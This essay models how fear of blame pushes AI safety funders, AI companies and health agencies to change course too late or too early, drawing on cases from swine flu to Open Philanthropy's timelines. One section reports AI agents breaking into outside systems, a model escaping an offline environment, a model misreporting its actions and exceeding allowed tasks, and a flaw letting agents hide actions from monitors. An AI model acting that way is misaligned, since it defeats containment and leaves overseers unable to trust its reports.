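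Some evidence of this behaviour comes from financial analysts. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Analysts make many forecasts that their employers can check within months. The effect could be stronger in AI safety, where employers have less evidence of how able people are, or weaker, because many people there admire independent thinking.

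To add herding to the blame model, suppose that a mistake brings half as much blame when most other funders have made it too. If the others all keep their old plans, the expected blame for waiting is *p* × 0.45, and the director's threshold rises from 53% to 69%. If the others have all pivoted, a needless pivot brings 0.5 units of blame, and the threshold falls to 36%.

A director who puts the probability at 50% will therefore do whatever the others are doing. A field of such directors could keep its old plans for years and then abandon them within months, even though the evidence had changed gradually. Herding favours waiting only while most people are waiting, and later it can push leaders towards alarm. It also makes agreement between funders poor evidence, because ten funders who copy an eleventh add no new information.

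The same incentives could affect people throughout the field. A programme officer, who chooses grants for a funder, may hope to work for another funder. If she recommends closing the theoretical programme, her name will be on the memo, but few people will remember if she recommends renewal, as officers elsewhere are doing. Board members can postpone a decision by asking for one more report. Donors may take each other's continued support as a sign that the old plan is sound. The head of an AI company who halts a project will have to explain the lost revenue within months to investors who can see competitors carrying on. These are predictions from the model, and the evidence from drugs, elections and finance supports them only by analogy.

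The memory of public failure may also keep a whole field quiet. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed old predictions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people often exaggerate how extreme it was. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of that early optimism.

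Some of that caution was surely sensible, because failed predictions are a reason to lower one's estimate. But if other experts kept their estimates and only stopped voicing them to avoid ridicule, anyone who took their silence as evidence would have put *p* too low. The history does not show how many experts were in each group. Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority that same year, despite the record of disappointment.

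### Bets that make sense only if AI comes soon

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the choice from a leader's point of view in *Import AI 405* (March 2025). He wrote that he expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably before the end of the current presidential term. Yet the policies he had promoted were all "no regret" actions that would be useful whether it came in 2030 or 2040. These policies included independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, and better security at AI companies.

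He asked whether these would be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". But he worried that people might regret stronger measures if AI took longer. Extreme security would slow companies down and make their employees miserable, and the companies might later abandon it. Compulsory testing before release could provoke a backlash, as a proposed AI safety law in California had in 2024. Dramatic warnings about particular misuses might give somebody the idea, and if nothing happened, they could make him look alarmist and lead people to ignore later warnings.

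Some readers were indignant that a founder of a company concerned about AI risk was worried about slowing progress. Others replied that he was arguing for taking the stronger measures more seriously, a reading that fits the text better. Most of the downsides he listed are also real harms to other people, not merely blame.

Still, "no regret" policies appeal to someone who fears blame, because nobody can call them a mistake, no matter when AI arrives. They also give a good reason to demand somewhat stronger evidence before doing more. If these policies would prevent 3 of the 9 units of harm that acting late would cause, the stronger measures can prevent only the remaining 6, and the right threshold for adopting them rises from 10% to 1/7, or about 14%. That is still far below "probably", so on these invented numbers Clark's timelines would have justified the stronger measures. If needless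 measures did as much harm as missing ones, the threshold would be 50% and the choice would be close.

Clark had some experience of warning early. In 2019 he worked at OpenAI, which at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later*, a post on Clark's essay about that decision, that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. Clark compared predicting AI risks to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still be very unlikely to get the timing right. He may have learned something true about forecasting, or he may have become too wary after one embarrassing experience, as the hot stove effect would predict.

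### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company that considers stopping alone has all these worries. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that pledge.

The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do research on the most advanced systems. The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

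In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds for danger had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company also blamed a political climate that favoured growth over safety rules, and said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

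Anthropic will no longer promise to stop unless others do, which looks like herding from outside. A leader who herds avoids moving alone because it brings more blame, whereas Anthropic argues that moving alone does less good. In terms of the original pivot threshold, it argues that a lone pause has a small *L* and a large *C*.

Some of the new policy's details fit the company's explanation. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and could not make a strong case that its models were safe. It made a similar promise in case all its competitors had strong safety measures and it did not. A company leader who feared only being wrong alone would probably not have made the first promise. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead, and may rarely have to conclude that it is. It also earns money by not pausing, which would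 give it a reason to drop the pledge even if nobody would be blamed for the outcome.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes another way accountability could have favoured waiting. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work altogether, which gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. Anthropic says it adopted the relevant safeguards anyway in uncertain cases, so the incentive did not always determine what it did. But the incentive would have grown stronger as the safeguards became more expensive.

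Williams and Freund support the change on balance, because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a pledge it won't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let the company weaken its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But they identify two losses. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation more under the old pledge. A real pause would also have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act, in which case pausing alone would do more good than the collective action argument implies.

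The company was still blamed for choosing to carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the company broke its commitments. In February, it could most easily have avoided criticism by leaving the pledge alone, since no model had yet triggered it. This counts against the idea that the leaders were merely avoiding blame, unless they accepted some criticism then to avoid much more later, when they would have had to choose between stopping and openly breaking their word.

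### When caution is sound

Leaders who wait may see drawbacks to changing strategy that their critics overlook. A funder that closes a research programme cannot simply reopen it two years later, because the team will have scattered and good researchers will hesitate to join. Laws can be even harder to reverse. Clark argued in his essay on GPT-2 that governments rarely give back powers, so a law passed in response to a mistaken forecast could last much longer than the forecast. Drawbacks like these belong in *C*, and they raise the correct threshold regardless of how much the leader cares about blame.

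Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should not treat AI timelines as a debate between short and long. A funder that keeps part of its money in theoretical research may therefore be hedging sensibly against uncertainty about when AI will arrive, even if it looks timid to people who are sure it will come within three years.

One way to tell sound caution from fear of blame is to look at what else the leader refuses to do. A leader has reason to avoid steps that are hard to undo, but that doesn't justify refusing to publish a probability or to fund a small trial of short-term projects with uncommitted money. A leader who refuses even these is more likely to be worried about looking foolish. This test isn't conclusive, since a small funder may have too few staff for a trial, and a published probability can have political effects.

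A funder whose money all comes from one committed donor may escape much of the pressure, because its director doesn't have to satisfy thousands of small donors or win an election. Suppose the donor cares little about needless pivots, so that *E* falls from 1 to 0.2 while *aB* stays at 0.9. The director's threshold then falls from 53% to 18%. But the director now depends on one person's opinion, and if that person loves the old programme, the pressure to keep it could be greater than any crowd would apply. The staff also still have colleagues at other organisations, where they may need a job.

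### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had one main source of money and tried to use the freedom this gave it. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, compared philanthropy with venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A funder that works this way should expect most of its projects to fail and be willing to make grants without strong evidence or expert agreement. Karnofsky even worried that explaining the organisation's grants in public might lead staff to avoid good grants that they expected to be hard to justify in writing.

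Experimental evidence supports part of this approach. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways of getting decision-makers to stop putting money into losing projects, and found that making bad outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. But their participants had evidence that a project was failing, whereas a funder's old plan can be meeting its goals when news about AI makes it less useful.

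In the blame model, hits-based giving lowers *E*, the blame for a needless pivot. If the funder's donor and board forgive nine-tenths of that blame, *E* falls to 0.1. People still trace only one late pivot in ten, so *aB* stays at 0.9. The director's threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, which is the right threshold for society. If the donor and board forgave 99%, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and the director would pivot on almost any rumour.

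This works only if they do not also forgive late pivots. If they excuse nine-tenths of the blame for being late as well, because they think every bold funder misses something, *aB* falls to 0.09 and the threshold returns to 0.1/0.19, or 53%. The director feels much less pressure but has as much reason to wait as before.

Karnofsky's essay is mostly about grants that fail, but its logic applies at least as strongly to grants that a funder never makes. If one success outweighs nine failures, the worst mistake is to turn down the success. Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, publishes a list of such mistakes, including its decisions not to back Apple and Google. It can do so because those companies found other investors and grew. A hits-based funder whose rejected projects never found money elsewhere could forgive its visible failures and still never notice most of its missed chances.

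## When accountability favours alarm

The director in the blame model waits because people trace only one late pivot in ten to whoever was responsible. A disaster can change that quickly. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, an inquiry publishes every warning that officials ignored, and donors start asking each funder how it would deal with the next one. People will now certainly trace a late pivot to the director (*a* = 1) and punish it heavily (*B* = 30), while a needless pivot still brings 1 unit of blame. The director's threshold falls from 53% to 1/31, or about 3%, well below society's 10%.

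At a probability of 5%, this director expects 1.5 units of blame for waiting and 0.95 for pivoting, and so pivots. But society's expected loss is 0.95 units from pivoting and only 0.45 from waiting. Fear of blame now makes the director pivot too early, rather than too late as before.

But a disaster is also evidence. If the accident gives the director good reason to raise the probability from 5% to 12%, pivoting is right even for someone who doesn't care about blame. Outsiders who see a funder change course after an accident can't tell from the timing alone whether the funder acted out of fear or had learned something.

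### Accountability ping-pong

Some organisations are blamed alternately for missing threats and for raising false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this *accountability ping-pong*. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons of mass destruction that the agencies had reported.

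In Tetlock and Mellers's account, an agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for giving a warning. It then gives more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again until it misses another threat. Opinion about information sharing between agencies swung in a similar way. After 2001, reviewers wanted agencies to share more, and critics attacked the CIA for staying out of a network that many agencies used. Then an American soldier in Iraq leaked a huge number of confidential documents from that network, and the CIA's refusal to join looked wise.

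Tetlock and Mellers distinguish an agency's threshold from its accuracy in telling real threats from false ones. Blame easily shifts the threshold without improving accuracy. Suppose a funder receives a hundred warnings, twenty of them real, and a missed pivot is nine times as bad as a needless one. The table gives invented results for three ways of responding.

| How the funder responds | Real warnings it acts on (of 20) | False warnings it acts on (of 80) | Total loss |
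|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 6 | 5 | 131 |
| Low threshold, same accuracy | 19 | 55 | 64 |
| Greater accuracy | 17 | 13 | 40 |

Critics who count the 14 missed threats in the first row will push the funder towards the second, while those who count the 55 false alarms in the second row will push it back. Because a missed threat counts more heavily than a false alarm here, the move towards alarm halves the loss, so pressure in that direction can do good. If the two mistakes counted equally, the same move would roughly triple the loss, from 19 units to 56. Neither group of critics is asking for greater accuracy, which gives the lowest loss in either case.

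Politicians make the problem worse when they refuse to accept any risk of missing a threat. Few want to say publicly what chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city they would tolerate. But an agency that must never miss one has to accept unlimited false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers mention a book in which Vice President Dick Cheney treats even a 1% chance as intolerable in the case of Iraq. A 1% threshold makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

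Agencies can also protect themselves from both kinds of blame by being vague. If analysts write that a country "might" collapse, readers may take that to mean a 10% chance or a 70% chance, and no outcome can prove the analysts wrong. An AI safety leader who expects criticism from both sides has the same incentive to say that powerful AI "could well" arrive soon, and to keep the strategy unchanged.

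Tetlock and Mellers argue for this cycle but do not measure it, and they describe their own graphs of the agencies' performance as almost entirely speculative. The two famous failures fit the cycle, but that doesn't show that blame for the first caused the second. The politicians the agencies answered to also wanted different things from them in 2003 than in 2001.

### Three flu and Ebola alarms, and Zika

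Health authorities' decisions are easier to study because more of the evidence is public. In early 1976, a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The government had to decide quickly whether to order a vaccine, because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's batch. Normally they would then have slaughtered the roosters, which would have prevented them from making more vaccine for several months.

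David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. The memo setting out the options said that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed, and about 45 million people had the vaccine within ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials later put the risk at about 1 in 105,000. The government suspended the programme in December, an article in *The New York Times* called it a fiasco, and in February a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

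This account comes from *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), in which Sencer was defending his own decision. He and Millar still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The vaccine may not have been the only reason for his dismissal, since the secretary had been in office for less than two weeks and new governments often replace senior officials. Even so, the blame for needless action was far greater than Sencer's memo allowed for. He had counted the cost of a false alarm in money, but the programme's critics could point to people it had paralysed.

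One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it rather than giving it to people straight away. That would have met the manufacturers' deadline without putting anyone at risk. The worry was that an outbreak would spread faster than people could be vaccinated.

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over another flu virus, H1N1, which proved much milder than many had feared. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of vastly overestimating the danger. They complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear, and suspected that drug companies had influenced major decisions. The vote was 60 to 1, according to CIDRAP News' *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response* (2010).

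An outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote a well-known history of the 1976 programme, judged WHO less harshly. It rejected the charge that WHO had overstated the threat (CIDRAP News, *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*, 2011). It found shortcomings but no evidence of malfeasance (Infection Control Today, *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*), and concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

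With Ebola, reviewers instead blamed WHO for waiting. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August 2014, nearly a year after the first case in Guinea, and the outbreak went on to kill more than 11,300 people. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO itself had set up, called the delay unjustifiable. Experienced staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had sent warnings from the field.

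The panel listed the earlier criticism over H1N1 among many causes of the delay, along with unreliable data, worry about harming the economies of the affected countries, and reluctance to challenge their governments. A second group of experts, from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, had seen internal WHO memos. According to the NZ Herald, the memos showed that WHO feared criticism if the outbreak turned out to be mild, as H1N1 had. This is unusually direct evidence that blame for one false alarm delayed the next alarm, although the memos also mentioned fear of offending governments.

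Reviewers blamed WHO as an institution more than they blamed individuals. One critic complained to CTV News that the panel had not recommended sanctions against any staff. Margaret Chan, who led WHO, admitted that it could have responded more strongly and promised a single new programme for emergencies. The panel also wanted an intermediate level of alert, because WHO could only declare a full emergency or none, and a fund for rapid responses. It added that the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if governments had carried out the reforms Fineberg's committee recommended in 2011. The H1N1 affair may have raised WHO's threshold for sounding an alarm while doing little to improve its ability to respond.

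In February 2016, WHO declared an emergency over birth defects that it suspected the Zika virus of causing, though the link was still unproven. Medical Xpress' *Public health emergencies* (2016) described WHO as under pressure to act quickly after its slow response to Ebola. Some commentators wondered whether it had overcorrected, but Sanjaya Senanayake, an infectious disease specialist, told MJA InSight that the response was "hard to argue with" and showed that WHO had learned from Ebola. Scientists later confirmed the link, which is some evidence for WHO's judgement. But even a false alarm might have been worth raising, since WHO could withdraw the declaration, as it did that November.

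WHO responded quickly to H1N1, slowly to Ebola and quickly to Zika, as the ping-pong theory predicts. But these were three different diseases in different places, and three decisions are too few to show that blame drove the changes. Organisations are also criticised for acting, as they were after 1976, when no pandemic came, and after 2009, when the pandemic was mild. So the model's assumption that a needless pivot always brings only 1 unit of blame is too simple. If a false alarm has recently embarrassed a whole field, *E* might be 5. With *aB* back at 0.9, the threshold would be 5/5.9, or 85%.

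### Rewards for sounding urgent

Leaders may also gain from urgency when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the invented director's colleagues and donors admire bold action, so that a pivot brings a reward *R* as soon as the director announces it. The reward comes whether or not the pivot later proves needless. The director now pivots when

*p* > (*E* − *R*) / (*E* + *aB*).

With *E* at 1 and *aB* at 0.9, a reward of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 53% to 26%. A reward of about 0.8 lowers it to 10%, so the director would do what society needs, but partly for the praise. With a reward of 1 or more, the director would pivot without any evidence.

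The size of such rewards in AI safety is mostly a matter of conjecture. Tetlock and Mellers remark that forecasters must sound as though they have bold new insights, but must also never be linked to a plain mistake. If so, the best way to benefit from urgency is to sound alarmed without giving a date or a probability that anyone can check. Their remark is about forecasters in general, and they offer no measurements to support it.

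*AI 2027* drew a great deal of attention with a title that named an earlier year than its authors' median forecasts. But this doesn't show that they shortened their timelines to get attention. Someone who cared only about looking urgent would probably not have announced a later forecast, as Daniel Kokotajlo did in November 2025.

Donors may also give more when they think time is short, and people may gain standing by agreeing with colleagues who already expect powerful AI soon. A researcher could test the first idea by checking whether donations rise after an organisation publishes an earlier forecast for powerful AI. To support the second, the researcher would need evidence that people with later timelines find it harder to get jobs or grants than equally able people with earlier ones. Even then, the explanation might be innocent, since an organisation that works on near-term risks has good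 reason to hire people who take them seriously.

Critics of alarm have incentives too. Paul Flynn, the politician behind the Council of Europe's report on H1N1, suggested in the *Daily Mail* that there might have been "a very profitable conspiracy". According to Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, neither his report nor a similar one in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, gave any evidence that WHO had rushed its decision to benefit drug companies. The United States had ordered more than $900 million worth of vaccine ingredients in May 2009, before the WHO committee under suspicion could have influenced the order. The journal's writers conceded this when challenged about the dates.

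A company that sells AI products gains if the public thinks warnings are exaggerated, and a commentator can become well known by mocking those warnings. These incentives are a reason to check what people on either side say, but a funder can't use them to work out whether the probability of short timelines is 3% or 30%.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it did not release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI announced that it had paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the pause both to the break-in and to early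 evidence that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, could be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, paused some of its own training that summer.

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Eight days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for release in October. Astra was not the model that had reached the internet. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that in tests Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

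These decisions were smaller than a change of strategy, because OpenAI paused and then resumed much the same plan. But its leaders faced a similar choice between acting on a warning and waiting, and people disagree about why they acted.

It is easy to argue that they were responding to evidence. Agents had repeatedly escaped from environments meant to contain them, and the model OpenAI shelved had done worse on safety tests than the one it would have replaced. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped, and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. These findings suggest that the danger was real, though OpenAI did not have them when it decided to pause.

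The measures also had downsides for OpenAI, which says the stricter security it introduced in August caused significant costs and delays. News of the shelved model came the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it had announced new products in the past. But OpenAI kept some of the value of the work. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the company plans to use the model as a basis for further training.

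The case that OpenAI was responding to blame is mainly circumstantial. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents, at a time when the whole industry was under scrutiny. If another agent had broken into another company in October, critics would have asked why OpenAI had carried on after two clear warnings. A short pause gives a company something to point to if that happens. Shelving a model is also fairly safe from criticism, because the users who would have benefited, like patients who die waiting for regulators to approve a drug, can't easily tell what they missed.

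Both explanations could be true, and when a precaution does little harm they will often predict the same behaviour. If a pause of a couple of weeks does far less harm than a serious break-in would, even a small probability of a break-in justifies the pause. Fear of blame would then only have pushed OpenAI to do what it should have done anyway.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, so the pause must have started around 20 September. The company did not report the incident publicly until 25 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so it was not reacting to public criticism of that incident. It may still have been anticipating criticism, especially after the events of that summer.

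OpenAI also responded more slowly than one would expect from a company ready to stop at any sign of trouble. Under its August rules, staff were expected to halt an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September the monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more.

OpenAI could publish records that would provide better evidence. If the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was set before July and had also been applied to earlier models, that would suggest that the test results decided the matter. If OpenAI raised the standard after the break-in, outsiders would want to know whether anyone had argued for the change on technical grounds. Minutes of the meetings would help, particularly if they showed how likely people thought another escape was and what they expected to lose by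 delaying.

If the summer's incidents revealed something about AI agents in general, companies whose agents had caused no public scandal should have tightened their security too. Blame is a more likely explanation if only the embarrassed companies did so. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that the two companies responded differently in August. But this difference is weak evidence that blame drove OpenAI's response, because Meta may have had different systems or may have wrongly ignored evidence that OpenAI took seriously.

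A company worried mainly about appearances would also be tempted to choose visible measures over effective ones, and to relax them once attention moved elsewhere. That makes outside checks important. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies risks from AI systems, announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting safeguards it used, but they had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The following day, OpenAI disclosed that it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Finding and reporting those incidents invites more blame, which is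 hard to explain if OpenAI only wanted to avoid blame, though less so if it expected the incidents to come out anyway.

### What turns the pressure around

Whether accountability favours alarm or delay depends partly on which mistake people remember. WHO hesitated over Ebola after being embarrassed by a false alarm, then hurried over Zika after being embarrassed by its delay on Ebola. An AI safety funder would probably find an early pivot easier to defend in the months after an AI accident than after several years of failed confident forecasts. A serious accident would also be evidence about the risk, but memories of it could keep the funder quick to pivot long after the evidence had stopped supporting an early pivot.

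Putting a named person in charge makes blame more likely, whether that person acts needlessly or too late. Sencer lost his job after acting on a warning, whereas the panel that condemned WHO's delay recommended no sanctions against anyone. A funder's board might make one officer responsible for deciding when to pivot, and people might then trace every late pivot to her. That would make her too quick to act only if they punished lateness out of proportion to the harm, as they might after a disaster.

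A public warning has a more one-sided effect because it helps critics of inaction. Médecins Sans Frontières had warned about Ebola months before WHO declared an emergency, so reviewers had evidence that the danger could have been recognised earlier. A dated public letter urging a funder to pivot would give critics similar evidence if the funder stayed on course. Advisers may therefore start issuing warnings to protect themselves. A director with a hundred warnings on file will look negligent if any one of them comes true, even if ignoring most of them was reasonable.

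The pressure also depends on what people expect of the role, as with the goalkeeper who is supposed to dive and the fund that exists to react to AI progress. An organisation can change what counts as normal by writing a rule, as OpenAI did for its training runs. A researcher who halted an expensive run over a false alarm might otherwise have had to justify the waste, but can now say that the August rule required stopping because nobody could explain the alert within half an hour.

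## How the timing of AI safety funders and research groups has been judged

If people judge late pivots too leniently, critics of an AI safety funder should mostly object to what it did, and seldom to how slowly it moved. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a good test case because it has funded AI safety since 2015, its staff put many of their forecasts in writing, and people who know it well have criticised it in public.

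### What Open Philanthropy expected and what it spent

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Alexander Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's current chief executive, still quotes the estimate with approval in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on timelines with a median date of 2050.

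Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and when somebody could afford it. She estimated the first number in six ways, several of them based on biology. One started from the computation a human brain does while a child grows up, and another from the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. The highest of the six estimates was ten trillion times the lowest.

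The forecast date therefore depended heavily on which estimate a reader believed. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. At that rate, an estimate ten times too high makes the forecast date 7 to 12 years too late, or less if spending on computers also rises each year.

Spending on AI safety has risen steeply since 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and groups into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

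The organization gives two reasons for hurrying. Many experts, including the head of its AI work, now think transformative AI may come within a few years. The organization also expects a lot of money from new donors and wants the field to be ready to use it. It thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer, so only part of the increase is a strategy pivot based on short timelines. The clearest example is a team it set up in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives in the next few years.

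### Did long timelines hold back the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group that was among the first to warn about advanced AI. In December 2025 he asked people who knew Open Philanthropy to correct his view of its history. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) claims that Open Philanthropy expected AI much too late and underestimated the chance of catastrophe, and that these beliefs controlled its funding and were promoted in public at the expense of saner ones. His main evidence on timelines is Cotra's median. He said he would be surprised to learn that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with shorter timelines had real power over large amounts of the money or over which ideas the organisation promoted.

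Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020. But he doubted that this estimate had much effect on technical grants, because people usually prefer to work on scenarios in which AI comes soon, which are easier to influence. Open Philanthropy saw a real chance of human-level AI within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing, when almost everybody else thought it was a long way off. Shah considers this "a great call in hindsight". Neither Shah nor Yudkowsky is a neutral judge, because Open Philanthropy had funded the research centre where Shah used to work and had given Yudkowsky's institute less than its supporters wanted.

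Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had linked spending to short timelines. In 2016 he wrote that AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes even without his 10% estimate, but that the estimate was an important reason for ranking it so highly. The commenter believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years, but admitted giving evidence for only some of these claims.

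The two sides are partly judging different decisions. Open Philanthropy could have been right to start in 2015 despite its long median timeline, if its threshold for pivoting was low enough. But even above that threshold, a funder that puts the chance of early AI at 40% has reason to spend much more, and much sooner, than one that puts it at 10%. So Shah may be right to praise the decision to start, and Yudkowsky may also be right that long timelines slowed what followed.

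They also judge Open Philanthropy against different counterfactuals. Shah compares it with most other people at the time, who did nothing about AI, while Yudkowsky compares it with a funder that shared his views. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a ship has hit an iceberg and someone is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit announces that there is a 10% chance of sinking within the week. Whether the man does harm depends on what the passengers would have done without him. Yudkowsky thinks people took the danger seriously only because of ChatGPT, and that Open Philanthropy's influence was harmful from then on. A commenter objected that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

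In this story, the man does harm by speaking, not by failing to help. Yudkowsky also thinks researchers tend to write harmful papers when their funder believes the danger is small and distant. Much of his complaint about delay is therefore about harmful actions. He may find actions easier to condemn, as omission bias would predict, or he may be describing what he thinks happened.

Yudkowsky published a long criticism of Cotra's method before ChatGPT was released, so he isn't relying only on hindsight. He told her that neither of them knew when AI would arrive but that, if he had to say which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, called her framework the best available but thought AI would need much less computation than she estimated. By 2022 he was arguing for timelines of about ten years and crediting her work. Yudkowsky replied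 that if a method can produce either 2030 or 2050, its users are starting from a hunch and looking for numbers to fit it.

Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason in the early 2020s not to rely on the 2050 forecast, but that doesn't mean it should have forecast 2030. Some people in the effective altruism movement had longer timelines than Cotra, and her report may have helped shorten them. Two years after the report, she shortened her own timelines.

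It is not yet clear whether Yudkowsky or Cotra was closer. One commenter compared their expectations of when AI will be able to kill everyone and run the economy without people. Yudkowsky has never published a formal forecast, but a half-serious bet and a tweet suggested a median between 2028 and 2030. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median would have been about 2056. By these estimates, Yudkowsky will have done better if such AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later. Counting from 2020, 2037 is about twice as far away as Yudkowsky implied and half as far away as Cotra expected. The commenter thought there was a 55% chance of such AI by then, and so put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to admit you don't know than to say a lot of things that are wrong.

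The published forecasts may also be an incomplete record of what people believed. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would draw others into AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. If the story is accurate, someone who read only the public reports would underestimate how seriously people around Open Philanthropy took short timelines.

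### An admission of delay

Berger writes that Karnofsky's 2016 view and the early investment in the field "seem very prescient in hindsight". In the same review, he says that Open Philanthropy was too slow in funding technical safety research in 2024, when it committed roughly $50 million. He thinks it was probably also too slow to hire people to work on information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this work was important, but for several years nobody there was clearly in charge of it.

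The praise is for a decision in 2015 and 2016, and the admission is about the years just before 2025, so both could be right. Berger attributes the delay in technical research to Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring qualified senior people and the disappointing results of its past grants in the area. He thinks Open Philanthropy was slow to notice that better AI models were making this kind of research more productive.

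The second reason resembles the hot stove effect, since a disappointing experience made Open Philanthropy less willing to try again. But it never stopped making these grants, and the new models were publicly available, so it could have noticed the change at the time. The first reason is a better excuse, because if the organisation couldn't find the right people, some of the delay was not a choice. Even in 2026, it says that a shortage of staff time is its main constraint.

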